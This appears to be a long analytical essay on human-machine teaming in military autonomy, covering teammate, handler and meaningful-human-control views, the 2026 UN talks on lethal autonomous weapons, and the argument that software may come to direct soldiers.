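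Barnes and colleagues call the human the "senior partner". For example, if the software has sent a ground robot to watch a bridge and the robot is running late, the human can tell the software that speed now matters more and see what it suggests. The human can also propose sending an aircraft and have the software work out the consequences, or overrule the software.

*Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control* (Madison, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024) calls for either partner to be able to detect a limitation and shift tasks to get around it. At the river, software might detect that one operator has not looked at two drones for ten minutes and offer them to the other operator.

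Mixed initiative works best when a human can undo the machine's action. If a scouting drone leaves its search pattern to follow a truck, the operator can send it back, and the platoon loses a few minutes of searching. Nobody can reverse an attack, so final authority over it is useful only if the human can exercise it beforehand, which they can't do when communications are jammed.

### What a team player has to do

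An influential list of what machines would need comes from Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*. They started from the way people coordinate, which in their view has four requirements:

- A basic compact: people agree, often tacitly, to work together, to put shared goals ahead of their own short-term ones, and to warn the others before they drop out.
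- Mutual predictability: each can anticipate the others well enough to plan around them.
- Directability: each can change what the others are doing when conditions or priorities change.
- Common ground: they share the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that they need to understand one another, and repair misunderstandings when they find them.

Even people with good equipment have to work at common ground. Klein and colleagues watched an Army exercise in which an important event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander could not tell whether a staff member had noticed it, so the commander telephoned to make sure.

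Machines are often bad at showing that they are in difficulty. When ice builds up on a wing, an autopilot can compensate without giving the crew any sign. The crew may find out only when the autopilot reaches its limit, and then they have to take over an aircraft that is already hard to fly. A human co-pilot would probably have mentioned that the aircraft kept pulling to one side. The usual remedy is an alarm with a fixed threshold, but Klein and colleagues found that such alarms tend to go off too late, or too early and therefore too often.

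They also identified a conflict central to the case for partnership. Making a machine more adaptable can make it less predictable. The platoon leader wants a drone that can adapt to an unexpected mortar, but also needs to know what the drone will do. Experienced human teams manage this through years of working together, while organisations with high turnover rely on explicit procedures. A platoon has little experience of how a drone will behave after last week's software update, so its leader may also have to rely on procedures, and end up with something close to the river play.

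Jamming also makes the basic compact difficult to keep, because a drone that has lost its link cannot warn anyone that it is dropping out. The platoon can partly solve this by agreeing beforehand on what silence means. For example, after two minutes without contact, everyone could assume that the scouting drones have moved to the upstream end of their box and that the armed drone will attack only what an operator has already marked.

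In 2004, Klein and colleagues thought that no existing or foreseeable machine could fully enter into the compacts people make with each other. At best, they hoped for a teammate like a young child or a novice, which would take language literally and miss nuance. *Roots and Requirements for Collaborative AIs* (2023) points out that they were not recommending that anyone build human-like collaborators. Part of their judgment is now out of date, since a current language model can restate an order in its own words and ask about an ambiguity. But a team player must also still be following that order an hour later, and warn its teammates if it cannot. Klein and colleagues' requirements for a team player are still in use. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) draws on common ground, predictability and directability to define how cooperative an AI partner seems to the people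 working with it.

### Designing for interdependence

Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich, who had worked on the ten challenges, later helped turn them into an engineering method. In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) tell designers to begin with how humans and robots depend on each other. A dependency is hard if one party cannot do the job without the other, and soft if help would only make the work faster or more reliable. In their experience, great teams often differ from good ones in how well they handle soft dependencies.

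Helping requires observability, predictability and directability. Observability means that each party can see the relevant parts of the other's condition and of the other's knowledge of the task, the team and the surroundings. Predictability has the same meaning as in the ten challenges. Directability covers suggestions and warnings as well as orders, so a robot that warns its operator about a ditch is directing the operator.

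To find out where these are needed, a designer breaks the job into tasks, lists what each one takes, and uses colours to rate whoever performs it and whoever might help. For the performer, green means able to do the task, yellow able but not fully reliable, orange partly able, and red unable. For the helper, green means that the help would make the work more efficient and yellow that it would make it more reliable. Orange means that the task cannot succeed without the help, and red that the helper can contribute nothing. A short version for the river crossing, with a final column added for jamming, might look like this:

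| Task | Performer | Possible helper | What the help requires | If the link drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a drone steady in the wind | Drone: green | Operator: red, because commands arrive too late | Nothing | No change |
| Spot people and vehicles on the far bank | Drone: yellow | Operator: yellow | The operator sees the image, the drone always flags doubtful cases, and the operator can correct it | The drone continues, with more mistakes |
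| Tell a mortar team from civilians | Drone: orange | Operator: orange | The operator sees live video, can ask for another angle, and knows the drone will wait for an answer | Nobody can do this well enough |
| Choose a route to the river | Platoon leader: green | Planning program: green | The leader sees why the program prefers a route and can rule out ground | The leader chooses without the program |
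| Carry supplies up a muddy bank | Ground robot: orange | Soldiers: orange | The soldiers see where it is heading, know when it will move, and can stop it | No change, since the soldiers are beside it |

The soldiers and the supply robot have a hard dependency, but they are next to each other. The hard dependency in the third row is more dangerous because it runs over a radio link that the enemy is attacking. The designers could make the link sturdier or improve the drone's classifier until orange becomes yellow. The platoon leader could also put an operator closer to the river, or forbid attacks on unmarked targets while the link is down.

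They could also let the drone decide when nobody answers. Johnson and colleagues built on a 2001 robot that did this. When it was unsure whether it could drive through an obstacle, it sent its operator a picture and asked. If no answer came in time, it decided on its own. This rule is sensible for rocks but frightening when the drone has to decide whether a group of people is a mortar team.

Johnson and colleagues tried their method in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Each team operated a simulated humanoid robot that had to walk over rough ground, drive a vehicle and connect a hose. To encourage autonomy, DARPA added a delay of at least half a second and rewarded teams for using little bandwidth. Johnson's team accepted the bandwidth penalty so that its operator could stay involved. The team came first of 26 with 52 points, against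 39 for the runner-up.

The team first automated the grasping of the hose as a fixed sequence, which kept failing because the robot could not detect whether it had a grip and the operator had no chance to check. The team then let the operator preview each step, and later change, repeat or skip it. In the five hose runs, the robot used 50 such sequences. About half ran without intervention, and eight failed, but the team recovered from all eight failures.

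One win does not prove that the method works, because the teams also differed in their programmers, operators and walking software. The robot's link was slow but usable, whereas jamming leaves operators unable to observe or direct the machine, so they can rely only on its predictability. Operators at the river would therefore lack much of what saved the hose task.

### Mission command for machines

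*From Tools to Teammates* draws on interviews with 17 serving Australian officers, from major to major general, and one civilian expert. The Australian Army hopes that mission command can be the starting point for working with autonomous systems, but officers gave reasons to doubt that mission command works reliably even between humans. Digital networks let senior commanders watch and correct small units far below them, and many do. One officer said that mission command and micromanagement "tend to go hand-in-hand".

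Other officers described mission command as a spectrum, in which a commander supervises more or less closely depending on how much they trust a subordinate's competence and understanding. This view offers the most promising way to extend mission command to machines, because a leader can grant latitude one task at a time. The platoon leader might let the drones choose their own search routes but not their targets.

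Trust between soldiers depends on more than competence. The Australian Army values integrity just as highly, and loyalty there is tied to "mateship", the obligation soldiers feel towards each other. A machine cannot offer integrity or loyalty in return, so soldiers judge it by whether it is useful, reliable and predictable, and they tend to forgive its failures less readily than a person's. During one British exercise, a new digital command system showed some units in places they had already left. Staff officers began checking every position by radio, and eventually went back to paper maps.

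The researchers thought autonomy could either strengthen or weaken mission command. Commanders might delegate more if machines made junior leaders more capable, or interfere more if they did not trust the machines. The researchers also saw a paradox in armies wanting autonomous systems to surprise the enemy but remain predictable to their own operators. The interviews took place in 2020, when most of this was still in the future, so they are better evidence of what officers expected than of how such teams behave.

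### A partner with nothing to lose

A corporal who misreads the leader's intent may die, lose friends or face a court martial, but a drone faces none of these risks. According to *From Tools to Teammates*, the soldiers who direct air strikes close to friendly troops have consistently preferred crewed aircraft, partly because drones lack "skin in the game". Drones in that role have mostly had human pilots on the ground, so some of the distrust must come from the pilot's distance rather than from software. The complaint still applies, even more strongly, to a machine with no pilot.

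Supporters of teaming can answer that fear also makes soldiers shoot too early. A drone can hold its fire while people shoot at it, and losing it costs only money. This is an advantage when the leader wants restraint. But people with something to lose have a reason to stop and think when a situation makes no sense, even if nobody prepared them for it. Testing can replace that motive only in the kinds of situations testers have tried. A machine's lack of a stake therefore matters most in unforeseen situations, where the case for partnership is also strongest.

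Another objection is to the word "team" itself. Shneiderman's worry that people will hand responsibility to something they call a teammate has some support within the field. Barnes and colleagues, who favour close collaboration, write that it would be a mistake to treat human teams as more than a metaphor for how people work with software. Software works from formal models and limited knowledge of the world, while people use emotion, imagery and rules of thumb as well as logic. A platoon leader who hears a drone called a "teammate" may expect it to share their alarm, which it cannot feel.

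Soldiers become attached to robots. Julie Carpenter, then at the University of Washington, interviewed 23 American bomb-disposal personnel and reported the results in 2013. Many had named their robots. They described frustration, anger and sometimes sadness when a robot was destroyed, and some spoke of holding funerals. They also told Carpenter that these feelings did not affect how they did their work.

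They may be right, though people do not always notice their own hesitation. The danger is that a soldier will delay sending in a robot meant to be blown up in place of a human. Carpenter's robots were remote-controlled, so attachment evidently does not require autonomy. Lyons and colleagues similarly note that a robotic baby seal can prompt affection with almost no autonomy, while a warehouse cart can be highly autonomous without anyone forming a bond with it. Armies could therefore give a machine more autonomy without also encouraging soldiers to grow attached to it.

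### A way of working

The best reply to these objections is that "teammate" describes a way of working, not a status. Klein, Johnson and their colleagues use the term mainly to describe what the parties can see, predict and change in each other's work. The interdependence table does not require the drone to feel loyalty, hold a rank or share the blame. An engineer could do the whole analysis while calling the drone "equipment", and the platoon would benefit just as much.

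Lyons and colleagues mean more by "teammate" than the engineers do. They think people cooperate more fluently when a machine engages the social habits that humans developed in foraging and warfare. This may well be true, but those habits also lead people to expect loyalty and concern, which a drone cannot give. The reply works much less well for this sense of the word than for the engineers' sense.

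By the engineers' definition, a machine can stop being a teammate partway through a mission. The operators at the river can see what the armed drone sees and redirect it until the jamming starts. After that, they can only predict what it will do, and the leader would be wise to give it no more freedom than those predictions support.

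## Between tool and teammate: the handler view and meaningful human control

Soldiers already work with dogs, whose behaviour they can only partly predict and whose reasoning they cannot inspect. A military working dog may ignore a command, but a good handler usually has some idea of when it will. The philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood, in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026), thinks soldiers should get to know opaque machines in much the same way. Supporters of meaningful human control start instead with the decisions that humans must make themselves, however well they know the machine. Under both views, humans and machines can cooperate closely, but the human stays in charge.

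### Knowing a machine by its habits

A system is opaque if people can see what goes in and what comes out but not how one leads to the other. Many AI systems are opaque even to their engineers. One remedy is explainable AI, which gives reasons for its outputs, but Wood doubts that this is enough. A soldier still has to decide whether to believe the explanation, may have no time to read it, and may lose more trust in a system that gives a wrong explanation than in one that gives none. People also trust each other without direct access to each other's thoughts.

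Trust also has several meanings. The psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman found that people who call someone trustworthy may mean that the person is reliable, capable, sincere or ethical. Wood imagines a system that guides weapons into enemy vehicles every time but never checks for civilians nearby. This system is capable and reliable, but one that hits fewer vehicles because it holds back when civilians are near may deserve more trust. He thinks enough testing could show that an opaque system is capable, reliable and even, in a slightly awkward sense, ethical.

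Soldiers also need a feel for the machine, which in his view comes from long use. A tank commander may sense that something is wrong with the vehicle before being able to say what. People who use a machine every day learn many small cues from it, and can act on them without being able to list them. Someone who has only read the design documents won't have learned those cues.

Wood also observes that pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows far more about why animals behave as they do. This is weaker support than it seems, because an army needs accurate predictions, and trust can grow without them. He concedes in a footnote that owners are not always the better predictors and that familiarity must be combined with some technical knowledge.

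### What a handler would do

A trained dog may not obey a stranger, and Wood complains that writers on teaming often overlook this problem with AI by assuming that the system arrives already trained. He wants handlers to join while engineers are still training it. They would find out what data it was trained on, watch it make mistakes, see how the engineers correct them, and try to trick or break it. A future handler of the armed drone at the river might spend weeks showing it drainpipes, tripods and farm carts in fog to learn which ones it mistakes for mortars.

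In the field, an officer could order the handler to carry out a task with the machine, but the handler would judge whether the machine was safe to use there. If the danger to civilians was too great, the handler would have to halt the strike. After the mission, the handler would help technicians find faults and have a say in any retraining. Wood thinks this arrangement also makes clear who is responsible for what the machine does.

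Under the handler scheme, armies would have to assign people differently. The operators in the river story may not have worked with their machines before that week, but a handler would stay with the same systems from training to repair, perhaps for years. Armies could no longer swap operators freely, and if a handler were injured, there might be nobody else qualified to launch a working drone.

### Where the comparison with dogs fails

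A dog usually makes a mistake because of something momentary, such as fear. Wood points out that an AI system is more likely to fail because of a programming error, bad or poisoned training data, or enemy jamming, so a single mistake may reveal a fault in the whole system. If the system is networked, the same fault can spread to many weapons at once. Handlers therefore have to learn different warning signs. It is also unclear how a machine could be sincere with its handler, as a dog can.

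Wood also wants armies to limit soldiers' attachment to robots, and cites a report of one soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot. He suggests pairing handlers with the AI program and loading it into a vehicle or aircraft shortly before a mission. The handler could then keep the same AI partner even if the vehicle or aircraft were lost.

This solution makes software updates a bigger problem, because the program is the part that an update changes. A dog's habits stay mostly the same from month to month, but an updated drone may look and fly exactly as before while classifying objects differently, so its handler has no visible reason to doubt old instincts. Even an update that reduces mistakes overall can introduce new ones in cases the old version handled well. A handler with hundreds of hours on the old version could then be more confident than a newcomer but worse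 at predicting what the drone will do.

Some of the handler's experience should still apply after an update to the drone's classifier, because the update does not change how the aircraft behaves in wind or how fast its battery drains in the cold. The handler could also keep the cases that the old version got wrong and test the new one on all of them before a mission. An army could freeze the software during an operation, but this would be a bad idea if the update was meant to counter a change in the enemy's jamming.

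A handler's experience with one drone only partly transfers to a swarm. If two hundred drones run the same software, what the handler learns from one applies to the others, which isn't true of dogs. But the drones also react to each other, so the handler can't learn how the group behaves by flying just one. The handler would have to train with the whole swarm, probably mostly in simulation. Even then, all two hundred might mistake the same cart for a mortar because they run the same software.

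Personal experience is also a poor guide to rare faults. Suppose a classifier makes a disastrous mistake at random, on average once in every thousand flights. A handler who has flown with it two hundred times has about an 82 per cent chance of never having seen the mistake. It would show up much sooner in test records from an entire fleet.

Wood presents the scheme as a sketch and calls for experiments on real teams. His case is strongest for common failures of software that rarely changes, and for the decision to launch. A dog's handler can watch its ears and posture, but a jammed drone gives its handler no cues, so the handler has to sense that something is wrong before the link drops.

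### From handler to collaborator

Wood starts from the comparison with dogs and ends by arguing that soldiers should regard these systems as collaborators. He does not think they are agents, at least not yet, but he argues that a handler who thinks of an unpredictable system as a kind of hammer will use it carelessly. He hopes that thinking of it as a partner ranking well below a human will lead the handler to treat it with care and still remember who is in charge.

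But people can be careful without this attitude. Bomb-disposal technicians treat an old shell as unpredictable and dangerous without being asked to think of it as a colleague. Seeing the machine as a partner may also strengthen the attachment that he wants armies to limit. His practical advice about training, breaking and sometimes refusing to use the machine works just as well without treating it as a partner.

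### The demand for meaningful human control

A handler could know a drone very well and still let it choose whom to kill. The British campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013. The group objected to machines that use force without any human control. It used the word "meaningful" to also rule out cases where a person presses a button whenever a computer recommends it, with no real understanding of what is going on.

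The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has become one of the main supporters of the demand for meaningful human control. In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), it mainly argues that people who use autonomous weapons probably will not know who or what they will strike, or when and where. The laws of war require attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians and to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain, and both are hard to do when the target and time of a strike are unknown.

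The strength of this argument depends on the limits people set. In the play for the river crossing, the leader knows the place, the time and the exact mortar in advance. If the leader widens the target to any mortar seen firing from inside the box, the leader still knows the place and time but no longer knows the exact target. The argument applies fully to a weapon that circles over a town all day looking for something that resembles a soldier.

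The Red Cross also makes an argument that does not depend on what the user knows. In August 2026 its president and the UN secretary-general said that the world was close to crossing "a moral red line: the autonomous targeting of humans by machines", as The Standard's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* reports. According to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026), they want to prohibit weapons whose effects the operator cannot predict and weapons that deliberately target people. An ICRC expert said that weapons of the second kind reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations", an objection that would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake.

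In a working paper for the UN talks, the ICRC (2026) also proposed restricting the remaining autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature". A tank is one wherever it stands, while a farmhouse is a military objective only if soldiers are using it. Under these rules, the drone could probably attack a mortar but not a group of people it had classified as soldiers. An attack on the mortar might still kill its crew, so a critic can reasonably ask how much dignity the distinction protects. The practical case for the distinction is stronger, because a soldier, unlike a mortar, can surrender or look just like a farmer.

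### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined the demand more precisely in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They derived two conditions for machines by adapting a theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people control an action if it responds to reasons and comes from a process they have made their own.

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the humans who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
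- **Tracing:** people can trace what the system does back to at least one human in its design or use who understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for it.

Suppose an operator at the river had marked the mortar before the link dropped, and two children then walked up to it. The leader would want the drone to break off the attack. If its software checks only that the mortar is still in sight and has not moved far, the drone attacks anyway, and the team fails the tracking condition. The team also fails the tracing condition if the leader believed the drone checks for civilians, while the engineers knew it does not but never considered how a platoon might use it.

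Control in this sense depends little on whether a human is in the loop. A system whose operator approves each target after a two-second glance may satisfy neither condition, and a drone whose link to its operator is jammed could in principle satisfy both. One difficulty is that the leader, the battalion and the army's lawyers may have different reasons, and the machine cannot follow all of them. The conditions can also conflict, because a drone that responds to more of the leader's reasons needs more complex software, which makes it harder for anyone to understand what it can do.

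### Decisions made in advance

In 2015, more than 3,000 AI experts signed an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Engineers who wanted to provide such control still had to work out what to build. In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023), van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO treat this as a problem of dividing up work. In their scheme, humans make all the moral decisions, meaning those that affect human values such as safety, privacy and physical integrity. Machines may carry out these decisions once humans have made them.

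Humans can make those decisions before the moral problem arises (prior control), or while it is arising or shortly before (real-time control). Prior control gives people more time to think, but they know less about the situation the machine will face. Real-time control gives them better information, if it reaches them, but perhaps only seconds to use it. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend settling as much as possible in advance and keeping real-time control for late changes.

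Van Diggelen and colleagues illustrate the limits of prior control with three naval weapons. A guided torpedo makes no moral decision when it hits its target, because humans made that decision when they launched it. The case is less clear for a smart mine that explodes when it detects the sound of a certain kind of ship, since humans chose the kind of ship but not the particular ship. An unmanned vessel that attacks any contact it classifies as a threat has still more to interpret. They admit that they cannot sharply separate weapons that make moral decisions from those that don't. Experts have to judge whether a machine has real freedom in interpreting its orders.

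The leader at the river has the same range of options when writing the target line of the play. "The mortar that the operator marked" makes the drone much like the torpedo. "Any mortar seen firing from inside the box" makes it like the mine, because the leader has decided what the drone may destroy but has not established whether such a target is there. "Anything that threatens the crossing" makes it like the unmanned vessel, and that wording might cover a family with a cart. Under the narrowest wording, the drone has no human decision to carry out against the unmarked team in the original story.

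Even a decision to attack a marked mortar gets out of date, because children may arrive after the marking. The leader could reduce this risk in advance too, for instance by letting the drone attack only within three minutes of the marking, but that would also reduce the chance that the drone stops the mortar.

Van Diggelen and colleagues add that machines must not influence the outcome of a moral decision through any autonomous behaviour. Taken literally, this would rule out the drone's recognition software, since people live or die depending on what it recognises. Under a more workable rule, humans would decide what the drone may attack and under what conditions, and the drone would establish only those facts for which people have measured its error rate.

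### Patterns for dividing the work

Van Diggelen and colleagues describe common ways of sharing moral work as "team design patterns", reusable solutions to a recurring problem. Their running example is a surveillance drone that flies low and comes across civilians. Somebody has to choose between a thorough search and the civilians' privacy. A human could watch the video and take the drone higher, or could forbid low flight over civilians before the mission. The main patterns would look like this at the river:

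| Pattern | Example at the crossing | If the link drops |
|---|---|---|
| Human and machine work on the decision together | The planning program estimates the risk to civilians on each route, and the leader chooses | The leader chooses without the program |
| Machine does routine work, and a human takes over when a moral question arises | The operator watches the scouting drones and steps in when people appear | Nobody can step in |
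| One human decides beforehand | The leader writes the play | The play still applies, but may be out of date |
| Several humans decide beforehand | The battalion rules out the farmhouse, and the leader sets the box and the times | The same |
| Humans decide beforehand and again at the last moment | The leader writes the play, and the operator confirms each attack | The drone cannot get confirmation, so it does not attack |
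| Machine recognises a moral question and passes it to a human | The drone detects people near the mortar and asks the operator | The drone can only wait |
| Machine makes the moral decision using a model of human values | The drone weighs the crew, the children and the vehicles | The drone decides |

The last pattern is controversial. Van Diggelen and colleagues report general agreement that the technology is at an early stage, and a computer model of morality has no experience of grief or regret. They suggest that humans might still have indirect control if all the machine's values came from people, and that this could be the only feasible kind of control in very complex tasks. If that counts, prior control would cover almost any machine that people had trained.

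They argue more convincingly for restricting where a machine may act. The Goalkeeper gun, which defends ships, can fire by itself, but navies use that mode only against fast incoming missiles in open water, where targets are clear and falling debris does less harm. An army could likewise allow armed ground robots on an open battlefield and forbid them in towns. If a machine is too dangerous and unpredictable to be acceptable in any setting, the same reasoning leads to a ban.

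### Soldiers and robot dogs in Maresland

The TNO researchers tried out their approach with the Dutch Ministry of Defence. They invented a country called Maresland, where an explosion has damaged a block of flats and nobody knows whether it was an accident or an attack. One team searches for victims, while another secretly gathers intelligence on possible attackers. Each team has three soldiers and five unarmed, dog-shaped robots with the abilities the researchers expected such robots to have in about eight years. In some scenes the robots are out of sight or have lost their network connection.

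Eight soldiers walked through the mission on a treadmill in virtual reality and returned a week later for a workshop on the values at stake. Van Diggelen and colleagues report that several considered meaningful human control important, but not if they had to approve many of the robot's actions. They also felt less in control when they did not know what an unseen robot was doing. The researchers concluded that the next design should demand less communication, rely more on prior control, and keep soldiers better informed of where the robots are and what they are doing. Doing all of this at once will be difficult, because soldiers also need time to absorb information about the robots.

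Workshop participants raised another difficulty with prior control. They said missions seldom go entirely to plan, so the robots would need instructions for many possible deviations. They wanted robots in a supporting role and thought human judgement essential for deciding which victims to treat first. They also raised practical points, such as that a robot's camera at 70 centimetres may miss a victim whom a standing soldier would see. They said trust is gained slowly and lost quickly.

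A trial with eight people and imaginary robots can show designers what soldiers want, but not whether one pattern leads to better moral decisions than another. The researchers did not compare the patterns. They propose three measures for later trials: whether people feel in control; whether they had the expertise, time and awareness to decide well; and whether they afterwards find the team's decisions ethically appropriate. The feeling of control is the easiest to measure but the least informative, because people can feel in control of a machine that is about to do something they do not expect.

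### Is "meaningful" too vague?

Almost nobody objects to meaningful human control, so governments can endorse the phrase without agreeing on what it means. Van Diggelen and colleagues warn that a ban on weapons outside meaningful human control would be open to several interpretations, and could impose irresponsible restrictions on the countries that accepted it. Such a ban would be harder to enforce than a ban on chemical weapons. Inspectors can test for a chemical, but they cannot tell whether a drone is under human control by examining the drone alone, because control also depends on the operators, their orders and where the drone is used.

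Diplomats have had the same trouble with other wording. The Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment" is no more precise. *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025) reports that delegates at the UN talks in September 2025 were still debating what "context-appropriate human judgment and control" meant. The chair had asked whether the phrase allowed people to exercise control indirectly, before a weapon selects its target (Reaching Critical Will, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*). This is the question of prior control, and if a treaty left it open, the platoon leader could not learn from the treaty whether the wider play was legal.

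One reply is that law often relies on general standards. There is no formula for how many civilian deaths are disproportionate to a military gain, but armies train officers to apply the rule, and courts have sometimes judged the results. Van Diggelen and colleagues compare meaningful human control with safety, which was also a loose idea when cars and factories were new but acquired training programmes, safety officers and technical standards over time. These comparisons show that a vague standard can become useful, but only where somebody other than the user has the power to apply it, whereas armies would mostly be judging their own weapons.

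A better reply is to put the detail into separate rules. A treaty could limit the kinds of target, the area and the duration of an attack, and require that operators have enough time and information to decide. Outsiders could use mission records to check compliance with at least some of these rules. "Meaningful human control" would then be the reason for the rules, so its exact meaning would matter much less.

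### What states agreed in Geneva

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. By December 2025 its expert group, the GGE on LAWS, had provisionally agreed in its *Rolling text* (2025) to describe a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript.

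By then the wording had changed again, to "control and human judgment". According to another United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the earlier version but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Turkey said, according to the United Nations transcript of its statement, that the references to control create no new legal standards and do not require constant direct human control. Prior control would easily satisfy this narrower reading.

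The member states met for a week in November to decide what to do with the report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding treaty. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to this, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that Israel was also opposed.

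On 21 November, the states agreed to a compromise under which the expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 working out an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The states did not decide whether it will be legally binding, and JURIST reports that the experts will make a recommendation on this once they have a draft. The experts still have to write the instrument's substantive rules, so the states have not settled how much control humans must have or when they must exercise it.

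The Swiss president of the conference called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed to a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Both assessments are fair, since the group must now write an instrument by a set date, but there is no guarantee that it will be binding. The convention works by consensus, so any member state can block a binding text in 2028.

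## The machine giving orders to soldiers

In the tool, teammate and handler views, a human directs the machine. The philosophers Sparrow and Henschke (2023) predict in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* that many future teams will reverse this, with software choosing targets and setting goals while soldiers do the physical work of carrying out its decisions.

### Centaurs and minotaurs

Their article responds to Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who led the group that drafted Directive 3000.09. Scharre coined the term "centaur warfighting" for teams in which a human directs machines, as a centaur's human head directs its horse's body. One of his examples is C-RAM, a radar-guided gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. The gun could fire without supervision, but American doctrine requires a human to authorise each engagement, to reduce the risk of hitting friendly forces. In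 a minotaur team, named after the monster with a bull's head on a human body, the machine directs the humans.

Sparrow and Henschke's argument has five steps:

1. Software is already better at the mental work of war than robots are at the physical work, and it is improving faster.
2. Fighting on land and at sea will need human bodies for the foreseeable future.
3. The most effective teams will therefore have machines making decisions and people carrying them out.
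4. These teams will act faster than teams led by humans, and will tend to beat them.
5. Armies will therefore have strong reasons to adopt them, including the moral reason that fewer of their own soldiers will die.

The first premise reverses what early AI researchers expected. They thought chess and mathematics would be difficult for machines because people find them difficult, but seeing, walking and handling objects turned out to be much harder. Sparrow and Henschke think military writers overlook this because the best-known unmanned systems fly, so they don't have to deal with mud or stairs. People still have to clear buildings, load guns and service ships' engines, but software can combine satellite images, video and intercepted signals faster than people can.

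Scharre objected that machines lack the moral judgment to choose targets. Sparrow and Henschke reply that the setting often makes the choice easy, for instance when every enemy submarine or tank in an area is a legitimate target. This is a good answer for submarines, but it helps much less at the river crossing, where what looks like a mortar team may be a family with a cart.

Their best evidence comes from civilian work. In Amazon's warehouses, software tells workers what to collect and where to find it. The workers could not manage without the software, because it stores goods wherever that saves time rather than in fixed places. Software also assigns many long-haul truck drivers their loads and routes and monitors how they drive.

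But software can run a warehouse more easily than a battle, because it has a record of where everything in the warehouse is, while an enemy hides, sets up decoys and jams the sensors. Sparrow and Henschke accept part of this point, writing that machines do well at war games but could not yet direct real operations because simulations do not represent units and terrain accurately enough.

### Scharre's reply

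Scharre and Sparrow (2023), in *AI*, a podcast discussion for the US Army War College, agreed on more than their metaphors suggest. Scharre even abandoned the example behind his centaur metaphor, the chess teams of humans and computers that once beat either playing alone, saying that chess programs had become so good that the human "just gets in the way". Garry Kasparov, who had promoted the centaur idea, now prefers to compare the human to a shepherd, who picks the right program for each job and lets it work.

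Scharre's main reply was that societies choose how to use a technology. China and the United States use facial recognition very differently, although the technology is much the same. An army could likewise reserve some decisions for humans even if machines were better at making them. Scharre regards decisions about the use of force as the essence of the military profession, and said that some of the people he had met who were most conservative about autonomy were soldiers. He also expected officers to welcome a machine's speed and precision but to distrust a strange plan whose value becomes clear only later, as with some computer moves in chess.

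Sparrow had seen similar caution. He used to ask people who said AI would outperform humans whether they would build the next submarines with no room for a crew, and few said yes.

The weakness of Scharre's reply is that an army's choices depend partly on what its rivals do. He acknowledged that a business with poor technology goes bankrupt, whereas a country that neglects its defence may cease to exist. In a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he said that if a rival's machines make bad decisions but make them faster, others may have to speed up as well. His reply is therefore stronger for a plan that officers write the evening before than for missile defence, where a few seconds can decide the outcome.

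### How advice becomes an order

A machine could end up directing soldiers without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose the radio link at the river returns for a few minutes, and the planning program at battalion headquarters sends out a position for every soldier in the platoon. It assigns two soldiers with a machine gun to a ditch downstream, but the platoon leader would rather put them in an orchard, which has better cover.

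The plan is already the default by the time the leader reads it. Every soldier has it on a screen, and the neighbouring platoon has planned its own fire assuming there will be a gun in the ditch. To use the orchard instead, the leader has to contact all of them.

The leader also needs a reason to refuse the plan, but not to accept it. The program has used video from another unit's drone, which the leader has not seen, while the leader's only objection is a bad feeling about the ditch. If the two soldiers die in the orchard, investigators will ask why the leader overruled the program, but the leader can point to the plan if they die in the ditch.

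The leader then accepts because the link is about to drop and the vehicles are on their way. The record will show that the leader gave the order, although the leader would have chosen differently with ten more minutes.

Sparrow and Henschke expect this to happen partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. But they think deference will often be reasonable. A program that draws on many sensors may track the situation better than anyone on the ground, and a soldier who ignores it may endanger others. They write that its advice will in time acquire the "psychological, or even normative and institutional, force of orders". Sparrow added in the podcast that commanders who seldom make such decisions will lose the skill, which would make it harder to go back to human command.

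A leader can usually accept a program's advice without being under its command, provided the leader could recognise a bad plan and has the time and standing to refuse it. Such a leader may accept ninety-nine plans because they are good and still reject the hundredth.

Sparrow and Henschke sometimes apply the idea too broadly. They suspect that the Phalanx gun and its crew are really a minotaur, because the crew is unlikely to contradict the machine. But a gun that fires while its crew watches gives the crew no orders. Sparrow and Henschke also describe an autonomous weapon as the head of a minotaur and the people who load and repair it as the body. But people can maintain a machine without taking orders from it, as engineers do with a ship's engine.

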